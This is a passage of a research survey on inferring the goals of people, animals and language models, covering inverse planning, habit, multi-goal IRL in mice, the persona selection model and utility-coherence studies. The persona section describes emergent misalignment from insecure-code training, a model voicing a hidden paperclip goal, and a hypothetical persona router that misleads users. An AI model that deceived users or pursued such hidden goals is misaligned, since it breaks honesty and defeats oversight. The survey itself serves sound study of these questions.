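| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
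| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The Boltzmann observer finished ahead on all four tasks, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had given it the complete paths in advance so that it could concentrate its calculations on the right situations. Without this help, it did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks, even after 250,000 calculation steps. The limited planner needed to visit only about 2,100 situations on the gem task. The limited planner's clearest advantages are therefore that it needs far less computation and often identifies the goal earlier.

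The limited planner also had an advantage, because the researchers used the same planning model to generate the inefficient paths. It still did fairly well on paths from five people, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling task. But its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43 when simulated agents in the spelling task used a different rule of thumb for distance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the fall to how randomly those agents behaved.

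The method also needs a short list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) relaxes this requirement for robot demonstrations. It uses a limited planner to infer goals written as small programs, which can specify subgoals and their order.

### Confused goals, misguided plans and slips

A limited planner always knows what it wants and carries out its plan correctly. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added errors at both points. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by trying to spell "paer" instead of "pear". It then plans with a limited budget, as before, and sometimes carries out an action it did not intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The observer infers the original goal with the same particle method.

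A misspelled word shows why the kind of error matters. An agent has stacked four blocks that read "paer" from top to bottom. Turning the stack into "reap" takes four moves, because moving the blocks one at a time onto a new stack reverses their order. Turning it into "pear" takes six. A Boltzmann observer therefore assigns a higher probability to "reap", but people recognise a misspelled "pear" as soon as all four letters are in the stack.

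Alanqary and colleagues tested the model on 16 paths in the gem maze and 16 in the spelling task, with 18 and 27 participants after exclusions. Its correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in the spelling task. It fit people's judgements better overall than the Boltzmann rule or versions of the model with one kind of mistake removed. In one maze path, the agent wanted the red gem and wasted its key on the first of two doors. People immediately became confident that it wanted the red gem, although they knew the agent could no longer get that gem. Inferences based on the Boltzmann rule shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

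In the maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better than the full model when the agent had made only slips. In the spelling task, simpler models did slightly better on both slips and misguided plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that the planning mistakes there could be explained well enough as random slips because they took only one or two actions to undo.

They also fitted each model's settings to the same human judgements they used to score it. The full model's advantage held up under most settings, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that they designed the paths to contain exactly the mistakes the model accounts for, so the experiment can't show how well the model handles others.

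People didn't need to diagnose a mistake to infer the goal. When asked about the last two paths they had seen, 81% of participants noticed a mistake in the maze and 70% noticed one in the spelling task. In the spelling task, they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### When people explain an action by habit

Unlike these agents, an agent acting from habit may not be trying to achieve anything. Psychologists use experiments to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. In one, rats learned to press a lever for food, and then learned away from the lever that the food made them ill. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, as a planner would, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. A habit of this kind stores how well an action has worked in the past, so it doesn't adjust to a change in the outcome's value until the animal takes the action and experiences the new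 result.

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, asked whether people allow for habit when they interpret one another. In their first experiment, 264 participants watched someone take the same route between work and home either two or eight times, after which a shortcut opened. The share who expected the person to use the shortcut was 94% after two trips and 86% after eight. These expectations were probably too optimistic, judging by an earlier study of a virtual maze, in which most people who had followed a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later became available.

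Participants then learned that the person had ignored the shortcut. When asked why, 43% of those who had seen two trips mentioned habit or routine, compared with 57% of those who had seen eight. So people often use habit to explain an action afterwards, even though they rarely predict habitual actions. In a follow-up, predictions of the old route rose clearly with the number of past trips when the instructions mentioned habits, but did not rise significantly when they didn't.

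People predicted habits much more readily in a story about a doorknob. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In a later experiment, the average for counter-clockwise doorknobs at home was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first.

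Another group read that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. If his knobs at home turned that way, 32 of 41 participants attributed this to habit, and only one thought he wanted to trap his colleague. If they turned the other way, 27 called it an accident and five thought he did it on purpose. An inverse planner with no model of habit could explain the action only as a random slip or a desire for what happened. People also considered what the man had learned at home and how quickly he acted, which the action itself doesn't reveal.

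Gershman and colleagues measured human judgements and did not build a model that infers goals from habitual behaviour, but their results suggest what input such a model would need. For a language model, the closest equivalent to the doorknobs at home is probably what it repeatedly did during training.

### Overruling an impulse

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, does provide a model that can be inverted. It divides the agent into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function. System 1 suggests an action, and system 2 can overrule it at a cost. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

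V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ × (r₁(a*) − r₁(a))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' rewards, a* is the action system 1 likes best, and ψ sets how costly self-control is.

Suppose a person on a diet chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. The total value is then −1 for the donut and 1 − ψ for the kale, so she drinks the kale if ψ is at most 2. If she is choosing today what to have tomorrow, system 1 discounts the donut more steeply than system 2 discounts the diet. With Peysakhovich's discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, she picks kale for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. If ψ is between 2 and 3.3, she eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

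Peysakhovich simulated such agents on a grid with one donut and one smoothie, with ψ set to 5. Agents that started far from the donut took a detour around it to reach the smoothie, while agents that started close to it ate it. An observer using ordinary IRL saw 50 walks from every starting square and knew the true discount factors, but still concluded that the agents liked donuts, because only a positive reward for donuts could explain why some agents ate them.

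An assistant that relied on this conclusion would harm the person by bringing her a donut when the alternative was nothing. With ψ at 5, eating the donut is worth −1 to her, and refusing it is worth −5 because of the effort. If nobody had offered it, she would have had 0. Removing an option can never help a perfect planner, who could always ignore it, but keeping the donut out of sight helps this person. Peysakhovich argues that the mistaken inference would lead to such harms, but did not simulate an assistant causing them.

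When the observer used the correct dual-system model, she found that only system 1 liked donuts. But the model has two versions, which differ in whether system 1 expects to get its way in future. Using the "naive" version on agents that followed the "sophisticated" one led to the wrong conclusion, just as ordinary IRL had. Using the sophisticated version on naive agents still gave the right order of preferences. Even an observer who knows that an agent has impulses can therefore misjudge its preferences if she is wrong about a detail of how those impulses work.

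The model also assumes that system 2's rewards are what the person really wants. This is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Someone could instead describe the same person as a donut lover whose diet is an imposition, and would then give the assistant the opposite advice.

In this model, system 1 plans ahead for its own rewards, so it is not quite a habit either. Still, the equation can describe some habits. If system 1 gives 1 to the first task on a list and 0 to the other, and ψ is 1, the equation describes the earlier language model that takes the first-listed task unless the other is better by more than 1.

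### Inferring a routine instead of a goal

Drivers can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where he is going. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) take this as a reason to infer routines directly. Their method, ROTE, describes an agent as a short computer program, such as "walk left until you hit a wall, then walk right".

ROTE gives a language model a record of what the agent has seen and done and asks it to write up to 30 Python programs that could explain the behaviour. A program's prior probability is the probability that the language model assigned to its text. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. It then applies Bayes' rule, replaces programs that predict almost nothing correctly, and predicts the next action by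 a weighted vote.

With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, each additional correct prediction multiplies a program's odds by 45. A program that gets 18 of 20 actions right therefore beats one that gets 12 right by about 8 billion to 1.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and inverse planning to choose between them. They also asked a language model to predict the actions directly. The first two tests took place on a grid with coloured blocks, and the third in a simulated house. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models, along with the accuracy of random guessing.

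| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Inverse planning (AutoToM) | Language model alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| People, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| AI agents doing housework, next action | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

ROTE is clearly the best of these methods, but the comparison is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. AutoToM performed at chance on two of the three tests, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero on all three tests. Random guessing would have scored higher than zero, so those runs probably failed for some reason other than a poor theory of goals.

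The tests on the grid also suited ROTE, because the ten scripted agents followed programs that the researchers had written, and the people were acting out the same ten routines. ROTE predicted their next action about as well as human observers did. It did better than the observers on repetitive routines, such as moving up and down between two walls, and worse when the agent had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

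The housework test is stronger evidence, because its AI agents were pursuing tasks rather than following a script. ROTE did best on it when the programs could take any form. When Jha and colleagues required the programs to move between a fixed set of states, accuracy with their main language model fell from 0.54 to 0.44. They suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such settings better.

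A program can be a good description of a habit, such as a language model's habit of ending every reply with an offer of help. An inverse planner that attributed these offers to a goal of prolonging conversations would also predict other ways of keeping the user talking, which the model may never use.

If the model does have a goal, however, the program leaves out information the observer needs. Suppose a household robot carries toys to the chairs in the living room, and someone removes the chairs. If its goal is to clear the floor, it will probably put the toys on a table. If its goal is to have the toys on chairs, it may look for chairs in another room. The program "take toys to the chairs" predicts neither action. It also gives no standard for calling an action a mistake, so the observer can't tell whether help would be welcome.

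Programs can include goals. Some of the researchers' own scripts search for the shortest path to a block, and ROTE could in principle write such a program. But the method doesn't separate the part of a program that represents a goal from the rest. Jha and colleagues say that they predict only actions. They suggest that if beliefs are just dispositions to act, inferring the program amounts to inferring the beliefs, but add that researchers still need to test whether the programs match how people think about minds. In the terms of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, ROTE infers the policy but does not determine how to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

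### Errors that nobody put in the model

Each of these models corrects only for the kinds of error it was designed to handle. Alice's observer can recognise temptation, but would have to treat a habit of turning left as a preference or as noise. A model of limited planning can explain why an agent wastes a key, but not why someone who knows better turns a doorknob the wrong way. Python can express almost any routine, but ROTE considers only the few dozen programs that a language model writes.

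Adding every known error to one model would not solve this, because more combinations of goal and error would then fit the same behaviour. Even with the few possibilities considered in Alice's town, temptation, ignorance or a taste for one particular store could each explain a single walk. Observing more behaviour can help to distinguish these explanations, provided that the agent's weaknesses stay the same while the circumstances vary. An agent whose goal changes between contexts needs a different kind of model.

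*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for language models, fitting preferences and behavioural errors together generally predicts new choices better than assuming optimal pursuit of the intended preferences. Better prediction is a good reason to include an error in the model, but testing predictions can't reveal an omitted error if the new choices have the same flaw as the old ones. For example, if every list of options puts coding first, a habit of picking the first option could look like a preference for coding.

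## How can goals be inferred when they change with context?

Suppose a system chooses between options A and B in two contexts, X and Y, which come up equally often. It picks A 90% of the time in X and 10% of the time in Y. An observer who ignores the context sees the system pick A about half the time and concludes that it has no preference between them. If the observer instead infers a separate goal for each context, they conclude that the system strongly prefers A in X and B in Y.

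The second observer also predicts better. The single-goal model gives every choice a probability of 0.5, so its average log-probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The two-goal model averages 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.33. The difference is about 0.37 nats per choice, or 37 nats over 100 choices, which corresponds to odds of roughly 10¹⁶ to 1 in favor of the two-goal model.

Ignoring the context leads to larger errors if the contexts later stop being equally common. If 95% of real use takes place in X, the system will pick A in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), but the single-goal model will still predict 50%.

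### Mixtures and switches

The calculation assumes that the observer can tell X from Y. If she can't, perhaps because the context depends on an instruction she hasn't seen, she can use a *mixture model*. It contains K reward functions, r₁ to r_K, and gives each a weight w for how often it is active:

P(choices in a conversation) = w₁ × P(choices | r₁) + … + w_K × P(choices | r_K)

A mixture helps only if the system makes several choices under the same goal. With 100 choices from 100 separate conversations, choices from two hidden contexts look exactly like coin tosses, and the observer gains nothing from the mixture. With two choices from each of 50 conversations, the pair agrees 82% of the time instead of 50%, and she gains about 11 nats. With ten choices from each of ten conversations, she gains about 30 nats, most of what she would have gained from seeing the contexts.

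The formula assumes that the goal stays the same throughout a conversation. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* that many early methods made the same assumption about animals and robots. Those methods sorted whole episodes into groups, fitted a reward function to each group, and repeated both steps. If the goal can change partway through an episode, the observer needs a *hidden Markov model*, in which the active goal is hidden and the probability of the next goal depends only on the current one.

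Suppose a system has a 5% chance of changing goals after each choice and picks its current favourite 90% of the time. An observer sees a long run of As, a single B, and then more As. Either the system slipped once, or it changed goals and then changed back. The B is nine times as likely if the goal changed, but two changes are (0.95/0.05)², or 361, times less likely than none. A single slip is therefore about 40 times as likely as a temporary change of goal. Three Bs in a row are 9³, or 729, times as likely if the goal changed, which makes a temporary change about twice as likely as three slips. With four Bs, it is about 18 times as likely as four slips.

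Zhu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm:

1. The observer chooses K. She starts with rough guesses for the reward functions, the chance of starting with each goal, and the chance of switching between them.
2. For every step of every recorded path, she calculates the probability that each goal was active, using what the agent did both before and after that step.
3. She updates the chances of starting and switching. For example, the chance of switching from goal 1 to goal 2 becomes the expected number of such switches divided by the expected number of steps spent on goal 1.
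4. For each goal, she samples the recorded steps, favouring those at which the goal was probably active, and runs ordinary IRL on the sample.
5. She repeats steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The IRL in step 4 works backwards from the Boltzmann rule. When β is 1, the difference in value between two actions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a mouse with goal 1 turns left at a junction nine times as often as it turns right, turning left is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to the mouse than turning right. The observer then subtracts the discounted value of what follows each turn to get the difference in immediate reward.

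### Mice in a maze

Zhu and colleagues applied the algorithm to records of 20 mice that roamed a dark labyrinth with 127 positions for seven hours. Ten of the mice were short of water, and one position in the labyrinth had water. The researchers kept a fifth of the paths for testing and fitted between one and four goals to the rest.

Two goals gave the best balance of fit and simplicity in both groups. The thirsty mice first headed straight for the water, then returned to the entrance and stayed there. The researchers named these two goals "thirsty" and "tired". The other mice wandered around the maze before returning to the entrance, so the researchers named their first goal "exploring". The algorithm supplies only the reward functions, so the names are the researchers' interpretation. A mouse that stays at the entrance could be tired, but it could also feel safer there.

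The algorithm predicted held-out paths better than an earlier method in which rewards change smoothly. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that animals switch goals abruptly, but the two methods also fit rewards differently. In a simulated grid, the new method did better even when both used a single goal, so abrupt switching can't explain all of its advantage.

In a second experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. By the usual statistical criterion, either two or three goals were acceptable, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. In the "exploitation" state, a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In the "disengaged" state, it chose at random after getting no water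 and was correct 64% of the time. In the "exploration" state, it tended to switch spouts whether or not it had just received water, and was correct 56% of the time.

The third state may not be a goal. The mouse could be gathering information, as the researchers think, or alternating out of habit. The algorithm would return a reward function either way, since some reward function fits any policy.

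A mouse that has just drunk is less likely to look for water, but in a basic hidden Markov model the next goal depends only on the current one. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let the rewards depend on the animal's recent history as well. They report that this model outperformed models without history on both simulated and real animals. But the number of cases grows quickly with the length of the history. Just two positions in the labyrinth give 127², or 16,129, combinations.

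Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker's *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) avoids this by training a small neural network to summarise the path so far and estimate which goal is active. They used 238 paths of 500 steps from the ten thirsty mice and settled on three goals: finding water, going home and exploring. On held-out paths, their model's average log-probability per action was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. This is like giving the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Guessing at random among the four moves would give 0.25.

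That comparison may overstate the new model's performance. In the maze experiment, the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step, so the score may not measure pure prediction. In the example with A and B, a model with one goal for each option could take each choice as input, activate the matching goal and score perfectly without predicting anything.

Goals can also change gradually. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, developed a method that allows for both switches between goals and gradual change. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed as they learned.

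### How many goals are too many?

With enough goals, a model can fit any behaviour. An observer could explain the 100 choices between A and B by giving the system a new goal each time, which would fit perfectly but give no prediction for choice 101. The criterion that Zhu and colleagues used, the *Bayesian information criterion*, penalises extra parameters:

BIC = number of parameters × ln(number of choices) − 2 × log-likelihood

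If each goal needs one parameter, the single-goal model scores 143, the model with a goal for each context scores 74, and the model with a goal for each choice scores 461. Lower scores are better, so the second goal improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameter, but the other 98 goals do not justify theirs.

The observer can also test the model on choices she did not use to fit it. Extra goals that capture only accidents of the original data should not improve predictions of these new choices, but in practice adding goals may keep helping for a long time. The table shows Sheng and colleagues' average held-out log-probabilities for the mice and for recordings of robot arms that people controlled remotely.

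| Number of goals | Mice | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

For the mice, the researchers describe a plateau from four goals onwards, though the score still improves slightly. The score for the robot arms does not plateau, but the researchers stopped at four goals because further ones picked out brief gripper adjustments that they could not name. So in both cases they relied partly on their own judgement of what a goal should look like.

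The four goals for the robot arms are approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. Someone who moves a cup across a table does the first three for a single purpose, so a switching model can split one goal into several phases. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the number of "behavioural modes" from the data and says explicitly that two strategies for the same task can count as two modes.

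Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of each goal. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for a destination but may give up after repeatedly running into barriers. They had set the agent's rewards, so they could measure how well each method recovered them. Their two-goal model had a lower error than a single-goal model on the reward for giving up (5.60 versus 6.74), but a slightly higher error on the reward for reaching the destination (2.40 versus 2.06).

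### The persona selection model

A mixture of goals describes a system's behaviour in the contexts in the data but gives no basis for predicting its behaviour in a new one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a theory of what links a language model's behaviour across contexts. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the general idea to several earlier writers.

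According to their theory, a network that learns to predict text also learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train the network further to refine one of these personas, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with the Assistant, so its traits largely determine what the AI system does.

One kind of evidence comes from surprising effects of training. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, the model also began to express a wish to harm people. Under the theory, training favours whichever personas would have produced the training examples. Suppose a helpful programmer slips a security hole into one script in 1,000, and a malicious one does so in one script in two. A single insecure script multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious persona by 500. If the user asks for insecure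 code, both personas would write it, so the odds hardly change. As the theory predicts, models trained on the same code with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

Some behaviour is also easier to explain if a network draws on characters in its training data. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers began another Claude model's reply with the words of an AI hiding a secret goal, the model completed the reply by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training rewarded it.

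The third kind of evidence comes from the networks' internal signals. Some respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in ordinary text, and when researchers amplify these signals, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues caution that signals left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would notice them more often than signals that formed later.

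Other observations fit the persona theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, one Claude model answered no, then yes, and apologised, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. They may be right, but a theory is hard to refute if it attributes human-like behaviour to the persona and everything else to poor portrayal. Dividing behaviour into goals and errors raises the same problem, because an observer can call any behaviour that doesn't fit a proposed goal an error.

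### Inferring the persona first

Marks and colleagues don't write their theory as a formula, but an observer can use it to infer goals in two stages. She first works out which persona is active, then what that persona wants:

P(goal | behaviour) = sum over personas of P(persona | behaviour) × P(goal | persona, behaviour)

Suppose a hidden instruction makes a model play either the thrifty accountant or the hotel concierge from the earlier example, with equal probability. The accountant takes the cheaper option 90% of the time and the concierge 10% of the time, for both flights and hotels. If the model books the cheaper flight, the probability that it is playing the accountant rises to 0.9. The observer can then put the probability that it will choose the cheaper hotel at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she had inferred separate, unrelated goals for flights and hotels, she would still put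 it at 0.5.

The inference is only as good as her list of personas and her idea of what each one wants. It also assumes that the choice of persona does not itself serve a goal. Marks and colleagues leave open whether that is true. They describe a range of possibilities:

- The network might resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.
- It might contain a simple "router" that selects personas in a way that serves some further end.
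- It might be an alien agent, which they call a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop.

The least dramatic way for the two-stage method to fail is through the router, which selects the persona the model plays. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to play Alice normally and switch to Bob when asked about those Olympics. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so neither character lies, but the system as a whole misleads the user. To detect this, the observer would have to treat the switch between personas as an action and ask what it achieves.

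Marks and colleagues also ran a test outside the Assistant's replies, using an unfinished message from a user who tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means a probability question about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. When asked to continue the message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It showed a similar bias across many pairs of tasks, whereas the network it was trained from usually produced each result about 50% of the time.

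So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. That counts against the view that a trained model is purely a predictor of text, since a pure predictor would give both outcomes of a fair coin flip equal odds, whatever the Assistant prefers. But it doesn't show where the preferences come from. The network may have acquired them itself, it may have learned to tell stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other voices it writes in.

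### Whose goal is it?

An observer could attribute a goal to the network, to a persona, or to whatever is acting in a single conversation. Marks and colleagues attribute goals to the persona. A character in a generated story can want a promotion even if the network writing the story has no goals, and knowing the character's goal helps predict what happens next.

Which agent a goal should be attributed to probably depends on how long the goal lasts. Fixing a particular user's program is a goal for one conversation, so it fits Goldstein's idea of an "agent of the context". A reluctance to help with poisonings lasts across conversations, so it is better attributed to the Assistant. A preference that persisted whichever persona the network enacted would be a better candidate for a goal of the network itself. The amount of evidence also matters, because an observer who treats each conversation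 as a separate agent may have only a handful of choices from which to infer its goals.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) lean towards personas for a related reason. They suggest that a being's welfare matters only if its preferences are broadly consistent, and that a persona is more likely than a model to meet this condition. Their experiments test whether different personas nonetheless share the mechanisms that produce their preferences.

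### Do personas share a way of valuing things?

Gilg and colleagues showed two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let each model choose which to do. They randomized the order and used the choices to fit a number for how much the model valued each task. They then trained a *linear probe*, which predicts that number from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations as it finishes reading a task.

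On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of its training. A similar probe on a separate text-analysis model did worse, which suggests that the first probe detects more than a task's topic.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing Gemma's activations would change its choices. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The researchers added this direction to the activations for the words of the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. As they moved from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

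Next, they told Gemma to be a man who enjoys cruelty. His preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have predicted his slightly worse than chance. Instead, the predictions of the probe trained on the Assistant correlated with his preferences at +0.24. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it has the right sign. Across seven personas, a probe trained on any one predicted each of the others' preferences better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

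The probe's scores for harmful replies also changed with the persona. Gilg and colleagues had it score pairs of replies, one carrying out a harmful request and the other a harmless request on the same topic. With the Assistant active, harmful replies scored 4.52 lower on average than harmless ones. With the cruel persona active, they scored 1.15 higher. The probe on the text-analysis model scored harmful replies lower in both cases. The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the probe was applied to activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

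Steering with the Assistant's direction also controlled the choices of the other six personas, moving the probability from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. The steering could make the cruel persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does not simply make Gemma follow its persona more closely.

The simplest reading is that Gemma's prompted personas partly share a mechanism for valuing options, while the persona determines which options score highly. Personas can share this mechanism without sharing a goal. The system in the opening example could use the same internal signal for "good option" in both contexts, even though it marks A as good in X and B as good in Y.

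Gilg and colleagues also looked for a single set of preferences behind all the personas, as the shoggoth view might suggest, but found no sign of one. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the persona it was trained on. After they allowed for this bias, the remaining pull towards the Assistant was no stronger than towards several other personas. This is some evidence against a hidden agent with strong preferences about everyday tasks, but an agent that cared only about rare situations would probably not have shown up.

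Several results limit the case for a shared mechanism:

- Steering barely worked on Qwen. The effect was about 15 times smaller than on Gemma, though the researchers tried only ten pairs of tasks.
- Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged. The direction can control choices, but Gemma can evidently choose without it.
- When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen itself to be a sadist, instead of describing one in the prompt, the probe for the Assistant predicted the sadist's preferences at −0.10. A probe trained on the sadist predicted the Assistant's at +0.05.

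The last result may depend on the model or the training, because a probe did carry over to 11 retrained versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. Until this is clearer, anyone using a probe on a retrained model should first check the probe's predictions against that model's choices.

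## How coherent are the choices of current language models?

Gilg and colleagues could give each task a value only because the models chose consistently enough for one set of numbers to fit. Researchers disagree about how far this consistency goes, partly because they use the word "coherence" for four different properties of a model:

- Its rankings are *transitive*. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
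- Its choices survive irrelevant changes, such as a new wording or a swap in the order of the options.
- Its choices stay the same across contexts, for example when it writes a news article and when it answers a bare question.
- It pursues a task consistently over many steps, without drifting or cutting corners.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. If it always picks the option with the longer description, its ranking is transitive, but rewording the descriptions can reverse that ranking. The thrifty accountant and the hotel concierge each rank flights consistently, but a model that plays both roles ranks them differently depending on the context.

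### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for coherence. It concludes that value systems have already emerged in AI systems, and that larger models have more coherent ones. Its evidence consists of *utilities*, the economist's term for the numbers in a reward function.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question in both orders and counted the answers. If a model chose the parrot in 8 of 10 trials when the parrot came first and in 6 of 10 when it came second, they would record a 70% preference for the parrot. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so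 they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones to ask about.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the alternative has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the parrot 84% of the time. For two options, this rule is very close to the Boltzmann rule, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If the match is good, one scale can account for the choices.

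Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 models. The larger models expressed more decisive preferences, and the utilities fitted those preferences better. The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes and measured how often the preferences formed a cycle. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that coherence also rises with capability when models choose between realistic tasks instead of saying which outcome they prefer. However, it cites another study of such choices that found only moderate coherence.

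The low rate of cycles is good evidence that a single scale fits, and it counts against Goldstein's argument that language models are bound to have exploitable preferences. But the test is fairly easy. People violate transitivity mostly among options they value almost equally, and a list that runs from pet parrots to changes in the law probably contains many pairs that are far from equal in value. Averaging over the two orders of each pair also makes a habit of always answering "A" look like indifference. Even if a scale fits a model's answers, it may not drive the model's behaviour, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test that link separately.

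### A consistent ranking under a position habit

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the same models for transitivity and for the effect of irrelevant changes. They asked twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, to choose between two investment portfolios by replying with one letter. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

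For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the *logits*, the scores a network gives each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of answering "A" rather than "B". For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated these odds by asking the same question many times.

The table shows three of their six measures for eight of the models. The transitivity score is the share of triples in which the third choice agreed with the first two, so choosing at random would score 0.5. The label score comes from menus with two identical portfolios. It is 1 if the model picks each letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The third score is 1 if adding a portfolio that is clearly worse than the other two does not change the odds of the model picking one of those two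 over the other.

| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of labels | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
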